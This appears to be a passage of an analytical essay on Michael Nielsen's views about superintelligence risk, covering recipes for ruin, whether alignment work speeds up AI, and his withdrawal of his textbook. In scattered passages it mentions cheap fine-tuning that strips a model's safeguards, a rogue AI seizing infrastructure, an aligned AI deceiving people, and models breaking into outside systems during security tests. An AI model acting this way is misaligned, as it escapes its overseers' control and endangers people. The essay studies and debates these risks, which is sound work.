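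He doubts the guardrails will work because people can remove them cheaply and because they would have to hold in every ASI anyone ever builds. The second reason is also the basis of his case against relying on alignment.

Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo as evidence that some people would want to use such a recipe. This Japanese cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders first predicted an apocalypse and then tried to bring one about. Their attacks killed dozens of people and injured thousands, far fewer than they intended. The cult was rich and organised but lacked the necessary skill, which Nielsen fears ASI would supply. In 2026 he added that governments have a more ordinary motive, because arms races push them to be able to credibly threaten total destruction.

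How much the motive matters depends on how many people could act on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million would use a recipe for ruin if they had it. The chance that at least one person would use it is about 0.1% if 1,000 people have it, and 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%, if a million people do. The hope that nobody will use a recipe therefore depends heavily on the guardrails that limit who can get one.

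Nielsen's list leaves out defence. Even if people discovered a recipe and somebody tried it, other measures might contain the damage, as fire codes and fire brigades do. He took up this objection in 2025 and called it the best sceptical response. He answered that defences often depend on whole societies acting together, which takes institutions a long time, and that ASI might produce new threats much faster.

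### Physicists, economists and intuition

Most of this chain depends on whether recipes for ruin exist, and on that question Nielsen relies on the kind of intuition he says comes from expert training. In December 2023 he wrote that there are no real experts on ASI, just as the eighteenth century had no experts on cars, so people fall back on the expertise they have. Physicists, chemists and biologists who know some history have repeatedly seen simple rules produce astonishing results, from fire to nuclear chain reactions, so they expect more. He suspects that economists have little feeling for how much power is hidden in matter, while physicists often have poor intuitions about economics and scarcity.

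The prominent economist Robin Hanson fits the pattern. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and stressed the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. Others won't discuss the question at all. Nielsen gives the example of the programmer John Carmack, whom he considers too thoughtful and honest to be reasoning from self-interest.

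The theory plausibly explains why people disagree, but it is a weak reason to trust the physicists. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Bostrom recalls that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, often considered the father of nuclear physics, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Nielsen uses Leahy to show that a well-informed expert can fail to see what nature allows, but Leahy's and Rutherford's mistakes also show that training in physics doesn't reliably produce good intuitions about destructive power. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Nielsen guessed that plausible estimates of the power of nuclear weapons around 1930 could have varied by a factor of 100,000 to 10 million.

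Expertise can't fully explain his own belief either. Nielsen writes that for most of his life he implicitly believed in a "Friendly World", his term for the rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, and he was already a physicist for much of that time. Something besides his training must have changed his mind, most likely the prospect of ASI. Temperament doesn't explain the change, since he describes himself as a habitual optimist whose optimism this prospect is testing. That counts slightly in his favour, because he has come to believe something he would rather not.

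The physicists' knowledge also has a gap, which Nielsen himself points out. A threat may come from one field and the defence against it from another. He has noticed, for example, that experts on past climates often seem to know little about removing carbon from the air. Similarly, a physicist might judge correctly how much destruction is possible and still underestimate how well laws, prices and institutions can contain it.

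Early in 2025 or shortly before, Nielsen discussed this at length by email with an acquaintance he respects enormously. Nielsen thought the Vulnerable World Hypothesis was likely true, while the acquaintance thought it extremely unlikely. Neither could prove his case, because the question is "too distant from existing evidence". Nielsen expects that when ASI arrives, one of them will be shocked to learn why he was wrong, and he hopes to be the one who was wrong.

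When two well-informed people disagree and neither has decisive evidence, each has some reason to become less sure. About a year later, Nielsen was describing the hypothesis as very likely, and he has not explained why the exchange shouldn't have made him more cautious. If he is wrong, he would also have trouble learning it from events. He concedes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, since it concerns all the technologies people might ever develop. Decades without a recipe for ruin would not refute it, and finding one might kill the people trying to learn whether it was true.

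### How one disagreement changes the total

The numbers below are invented examples, not estimates by Nielsen or his acquaintance. They represent two people who agree about everything except whether a recipe for ruin exists. Each percentage assumes the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds ASI within 30 years | 80% | 80% |
| ASI greatly speeds up science | 80% | 80% |
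| A recipe for ruin exists | 80% | 2% |
| ASI finds it | 70% | 70% |
| Guardrails fail to keep it from people | 80% | 80% |
| Somebody uses it and defences fail | 70% | 70% |
| **All six steps (multiplied together)** | **about 20%** | **about 0.5%** |

The worried person's total is only 20%, though it is forty times the sceptic's. That person considers every step likely and still reaches only 20%, so Nielsen can call recipes for ruin very likely without expecting catastrophe. The table covers only this route, and the sceptic might still worry about losing control of ASI. But arguments about timing, guardrails or doomsday cults could not bring the two close together on recipes for ruin, because even if the sceptic became certain of the other five steps, their total would rise only to 2%.

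## 2024 to 2026: between those who expect doom and those who dismiss it

By December 2024 Nielsen's worry had led him to doubt whether he should work on science and technology at all. He wrote that the conflict was sometimes "gut-wrenching" because he had devoted his life to science. He considered changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist, and, as a more symbolic step, taking his neural networks textbook offline. He thought it would be "short-sighted and reflexive" to do any of this before studying the problem more deeply, so he wrote a long essay instead. His doubts now extended to technology in general, but he said he would probably leave that wider problem to future generations if ASI were not on the horizon.

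In March 2025 he told Sina that the essay had been very distressing to write, but that he had recently reread Elie Wiesel's memoir of the concentration camps and his own concerns felt like "small potatoes" by comparison. When Sina asked about the path forward, Nielsen said his instinct was "to want to slow down very strongly", as a driver speeding towards what may be a wall would stop. He said the instinct might be wrong, but he couldn't reason his way out of it. He was not very optimistic that a slowdown would happen.

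The comparison works because a driver can undo braking but not a crash. However, braking delays the driver by a few seconds, while slowing AI could delay treatments for diseases that kill people every day. The comparison therefore supports slowing down until somebody can see whether there is a wall, but it doesn't settle how long to wait.

### Faults on both sides

In his April 2025 talk, Nielsen asked why well-informed people disagree so strongly about the risk. People often tell him the reason is self-interest, which he finds too glib. A co-founder of an AI company told him, in nearly these words, that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was a doomer because he could get rich and famous on the speaking circuit. Nielsen doesn't see why Hinton would give up tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in company shares for speaking fees. Sceptics do stand to gain money and power from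 AI, but they have a far greater interest in staying alive. He concludes that most of the disagreement is sincere.

Nielsen is harsh about how both sides argue. He finds much of the writing about the risk "bombastic", or alarmist without being constructive, and thinks some writers mistake a good story for a fact. He says many of the sceptics he has met have never seriously tried to understand the best arguments for the risk, and look for small holes that would let them dismiss it. Some may find the subject too strange, as French aristocrats of the 1780s would have found the guillotining of their king, and others may find it too unpleasant. Nielsen also expects AI to do mostly good in the very near future, so people who worry about it will mostly keep seeming wrong. That is a fair warning about a danger that arrives late, but it also means several good years would be little evidence against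 his view.

People at either end of the dispute speak much more firmly than Nielsen does. Yann LeCun, then a leading scientist at Meta, called worry about existential risk "complete BS", as Nielsen recalled to Sina, and the investor Marc Andreessen titled a 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. At the other end, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares helped write, says that if researchers build ASI with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

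Nielsen is closer to those who expect doom than to those who dismiss it. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks the danger is grave and wants to slow AI development. He shares little with LeCun or Andreessen beyond enthusiasm for what AI could do. But he is less certain than the pessimists, and he differs from them in what he fears most. Bensinger and colleagues argue that ASI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Nielsen doesn't go that far, but he thinks an ASI that did exactly what it was told would still be extremely dangerous. In 2024 he gave the example of a system that obeyed Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo.

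### Loss of control as one case of a larger danger

In a February 2026 discussion of loss of control, Nielsen wrote that he, like many leading experts, finds existential risk from ASI plausible. He had answered several common reassurances in the 2025 talk. He argued that companies can profit from romance chatbots, trading systems and military robots that act for themselves, though sceptics used to say that nobody would build agents with their own interests. In response to the claim that humans would never hand over much power to machines, he said they already have, citing guided missiles, trading algorithms that contributed to a trillion-dollar market fall within 36 minutes in 2010, and the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike if the leadership was dead.

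Nielsen answers the suggestion that people could simply switch off a dangerous ASI by asking whether anyone could switch off Facebook if it turned out to be bad for society. The example shows that a useful system acquires powerful human defenders even if it does nothing to protect itself, but it is less convincing for a new ASI that few people depend on yet. He thinks a better reply to worries about ASI is that people will control it as they control other powerful actors, through laws, norms and institutions, but this would work only if those kept pace with ASI.

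He nevertheless calls it a mistake to let loss of control dominate the discussion. In his view, the basic problem is how much destructive power ASI makes available, and whether a person or a machine uses that power matters less. People who find rogue machines far-fetched may dismiss the whole danger, even though they have rejected only one version of it. People who accept the scenario tend to go into alignment research, which he thinks does not address the larger problem.

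One reader of the talk objected that loss of control doesn't fit neatly into the larger problem. A rogue ASI wouldn't need to discover a recipe for ruin. If people had put AI systems in charge of ordinary robots and infrastructure, the systems could together cut humans off from what they need to live. Nielsen answers that ASI is itself a kind of recipe for ruin. In a postscript of June 2025 he admitted this was a simplification, because the first ASI will probably be extremely expensive to make, but he expects cheap ones to follow. That only partly meets the objection, since the first ASI might be the one that escapes. Loss of control is therefore a special case of the problem of too much destructive power, though that power may not be cheap.

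Another reader agreed that the danger of ASI doesn't depend on whether people can control it, but thought the right response does. In this reader's view, companies and countries should coordinate how they build ASI if people can control it, and may have to stop building it if they can't. Nielsen had said that control was not fundamental to either question, which seems too strong a claim about how to respond. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop a terrorist with an obedient ASI, but it would do little against an ASI that already ran the power grid.

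### Why he thinks alignment work may add to the danger

Most safety researchers at AI companies regard alignment as part of the solution. Nielsen wrote in 2023 that alignment work poses a dilemma, because the practical work he trusted more than abstract theorising also makes AI systems more attractive and so speeds up AI development.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. The researcher Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s, largely out of concern for safety. It made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots, which often gave offensive answers, and Nielsen thinks it played a crucial role in ChatGPT's success. That success helped start a heavily funded race towards ASI.

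Nielsen calls such work market-supplied safety, meaning work that companies do anyway because customers, investors and governments reward it. In 2016 Twitter users quickly taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to use racial slurs and deny the Holocaust, and the embarrassment gave other companies a reason to prevent such behaviour. According to Nielsen, markets supply safety well when the harm is quick and customers can see it. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. Markets do badly when the harm is slow, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with carbon emissions. He expects many of the harms of ASI to be slow, hidden and hard to trace to any one company.

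Aviation safety depends on governments as well as the market, because governments certify aircraft and investigate crashes. In *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*, nescio13 (2026) points out that much market-supplied safety exists because legal and political institutions have learned to make those who can prevent a harm pay for it. This makes Nielsen's distinction between market and non-market safety less clear, but it also makes his problem look more tractable, because lawmakers could change what AI companies have to pay for.

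Nielsen also complains that alignment doesn't last. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars further training an openly available language model, which made it far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Nielsen told Sina that this was still a long way from being able to cause a pandemic. He found the same weakness in Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute trained on DNA from roughly 128,000 genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells, so the model performs very badly when asked to design human viruses. But anyone can download it and train it on the missing data, and companies developing gene therapies have a commercial reason to do so.

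He thinks the weakness is permanent because understanding reality is a clear, fixed goal, while people will always disagree about what a system should refuse to do. Armies, idealists and criminals will all want versions with fewer restrictions. By 2026 he was calling a powerful and stably aligned AI system an "oxymoron" and comparing attempts to build one to trying to make fire-safe matches. Societies have dealt with fire by changing buildings, laws and materials much more than matches.

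This argument is in some tension with his tentative support for open models. In a footnote of June 2025 he said he was "somewhat reluctantly" in favour of releasing frontier models openly, because outsiders can then test them more thoroughly. But Esvelt's group concluded that releasing more capable models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, and Nielsen quotes that conclusion with approval.

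In the same postscript, Nielsen wrote that he believed many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic "have made human extinction or some similarly bad outcome more likely". He called this a very strong statement and wrote that he had never hoped so desperately to be "totally wrong".

The judgement depends on two claims: that alignment work speeds up AI, and that faster AI makes catastrophe more likely. ChatGPT is good evidence for the first. The second depends mostly on whether recipes for ruin exist, so someone who doubts this could accept everything Nielsen says about RLHF and still think the researchers have done good.

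His advice to individuals is also hard to reconcile with the blame. He tells people to work on something other than alignment because there are always plenty of people willing to do what those with capital want. But if somebody else would readily take a researcher's job, that researcher has probably neither raised nor lowered the risk much. The charge is stronger against the people who first developed the techniques, and against the field as a whole.

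### What others have replied

Many readers took Nielsen to mean that nobody should align ASI. He replied by comparing alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. A swimmer with weak arms who wants to reach the Olympics will benefit for a while from strengthening them, but will end up swimming worse if they think of nothing else. He thinks alignment is likewise one part of making ASI safe, and that people have mistaken it for the whole.

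Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also works at Astera, raised a harder case, in which one ASI becomes so dominant that nobody can challenge it, known as a singleton. Humanity's survival would then depend on that system's motives, so alignment would be the goal after all. Nielsen replied that he had never denied that alignment is a goal, only that it is the main one, and that companies are likely to supply plenty of it. He added that alignment work has probably brought a singleton closer in time while making it less likely, and called the issue "genuinely very complicated".

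Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument. Companies have good reason to make a chatbot polite, because rude answers lose customers at once. But a system that behaved well for years and then took over would harm everybody, long after it was sold. By Nielsen's own account, markets are bad at preventing such harms. So the kind of alignment that matters most to Byrnes's argument may be as undersupplied as the public safeguards Nielsen wants people to work on. Nielsen allows for this to some extent, since he says only that markets "mostly" supply alignment.

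Another reader suggested aligning ASI to a principle such as not developing technology that human institutions can't keep up with. Scientists have often foreseen dangers early, as they did with nuclear chain reactions and mirror life, so an ASI presumably could too. Nielsen hasn't answered this proposal directly, but his general argument applies to it. He writes that unless one organisation with an aligned ASI gains "totalitarian dominance", others will build their own, and some will follow different principles.

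Even a dominant ASI that kept to the principle would have drawbacks. According to *Alignment is confinement*, a reply published in May 2025, an ASI that cared about human welfare would often have to hide what it knew, because people could use the knowledge for mass killing. It might also deceive people to keep them from making the same discoveries. Humans would be safe, but they would be its wards or pets. Many people would still prefer that to extinction. Nielsen hopes to avoid the choice by spreading the work of defence across society. He proposes that anyone choosing a job ask whether the work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds up governance and defences elsewhere. He admits that he struggles with this, because work on defences increasingly requires AI and so probably strengthens the companies too.

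### What he means by optimism

Near the end of his talk at Astera in January 2026, Nielsen said, "I remain an optimist!", although he had just called the discovery of recipes for ruin very likely. He repeated his old point about hubris in pessimism, but he had also developed his idea of optimism further in the December 2024 essay.

Nielsen's belief in recipes for ruin had made him deeply pessimistic for some time. Then Catherine Olsson prompted him to ask whether someone could hold that belief and still be optimistic. He complains that people divide the debate into "accels", who want to speed up AI and deny or minimise the risk, and "decels", who see a considerable risk and no remedy except stopping. As a result, anyone who mentions the danger sounds like a pessimist. He compares an optimist who denies the risk to a cancer patient who "chooses optimism" and carries on as though nothing were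 wrong. He calls this foolish optimism, and says a wise optimist accepts the diagnosis and looks for a treatment.

For Nielsen, optimism is a way of acting rather than a forecast. He could have said "I remain an optimist!" at almost any level of risk, so it doesn't show that he thinks the odds are good. He does have large hopes, and in 2024 he imagined an end to hunger and unnecessary death, and a "loving plurality of posthumanities" in which people live alongside many new kinds of mind. He expected the transition to a posthuman world this century unless progress slowed dramatically, which sets him apart from people who oppose ASI because they want the world to stay as it is.

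He has less to offer on how to get there. His approach, which he calls "coceleration", is to speed up safety along with capabilities, including kinds of safety that the market won't supply. In 2026 he said nobody was close to a convincing programme. He is interested in surveillance that protects people without giving the watchers power over them. For instance, a company that makes DNA to order could check encrypted requests for dangerous sequences without decrypting them. He doesn't think anyone yet knows how to build a whole system on such principles.

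He closed the talk by discussing two physicists he admires, Joseph Rotblat and John Wheeler. Rotblat was the only physicist to leave the Manhattan Project once it was clear that the Nazis were no longer pursuing a bomb. He knew that leaving would not stop the Allies, and the project's head of security falsely accused him of spying. He later co-founded and led the Pugwash conferences on nuclear safety, which helped make the nuclear treaties possible. Wheeler's brother died fighting in Italy in 1944, and Wheeler regretted only that the physicists had not finished the atomic bomb sooner. He went on to work on the hydrogen bomb.

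Nielsen believes Rotblat was right and Wheeler's choice to work on the hydrogen bomb was wrong, but says he isn't completely certain about Rotblat. He has similar doubts about his own decision to leave AI. He still feels tempted to work towards ASI, which would be "fun and lucrative" and might be the only way to help create a good future. Rotblat's example doesn't settle the matter for him, because leaving Los Alamos achieved little by itself, and Rotblat is a hero largely for what he did in the following decades.

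### The textbook withdrawn

In November 2026 Nielsen withdrew his textbook, a step he had called short-sighted two years earlier. In the note that replaced it, he accuses the frontier labs, the companies building the most advanced AI, of "knowingly endangering all of humanity" and says he doesn't want to help train people for them.

Most of Nielsen's new argument concerns people who believe AI might kill everyone and help to build it anyway. Suppose the chance is 10%. With about eight billion people alive, anyone who helps is contributing to 800 million expected deaths. But a person who thinks ASI is coming regardless may claim to be more careful than the competition. If their involvement cuts the chance to 9%, they save 80 million lives in expectation. Nielsen calls this reasoning "horrific" but grants that it has some surface plausibility. The argument depends on whether these people really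 do reduce the risk, and he thinks an independent jury representing humanity would reject that claim for "all or almost all" of them.

He gives several reasons. All the labs, he writes, have contributed to the race and broken important promises. Anthropic, for example, pledged in 2023 to pause if it could not guarantee safety, then dropped the pledge in 2026. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that commitments by one company make little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Winer reports that Nielsen also cites Anthropic's disclosures that its models had broken into outside organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic partly blamed a setup error that had connected the tests to the internet.

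This evidence gives outsiders good reason to distrust the labs' promises. It doesn't show that the world would be safer without a particular lab, because Kaplan's competitors might have moved just as fast. Nielsen doesn't have to show that because he places the burden of proof on the labs, which seems reasonable when they are imposing the risk on everyone else. His 2025 statement that alignment researchers had made extinction more likely was a stronger claim, which he would need to prove himself.

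He now dismisses any promise from Anthropic about the future as "safety theatre". That objection doesn't apply to laws, which don't depend on trusting a company. In 2025 he listed a pause or slowdown among the things worth working on, and by late 2026 some of the people he criticises were also asking for rules. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a five-part plan for legislation on pacing frontier AI.

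Nielsen asks readers to imagine ASI making technology advance 100 times faster while society adapts no faster than before. It would be as if the atomic bomb, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and the other technological problems of the twentieth century had all arrived in 1901, with an equally difficult set in 1902 and another in 1903. He believes the world would have become extremely unstable and eventually liable to collapse. nescio13, who agrees with him about the labs, finds less reason for despair. Despite their political differences, countries did manage several of these dangers at once, partly because a few superpowers could tell the others what to do. But nescio13 adds that countries need time and leadership to build the necessary institutions, and in Nielsen's example they would have little time. A better objection is that ASI might also speed up defence, though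 Nielsen doubts that institutions could keep up.

In one passage Nielsen comes close to the forecast he has always declined to make. He writes that rushing the technology while society's response lags "seems likely to result in failure on our particular planet". He plainly thinks the labs are rushing and the response is lagging, so together his statements imply that failure is likely on the present course. Yet earlier in the note he describes only "a significant risk of catastrophe", which could mean a much smaller chance.
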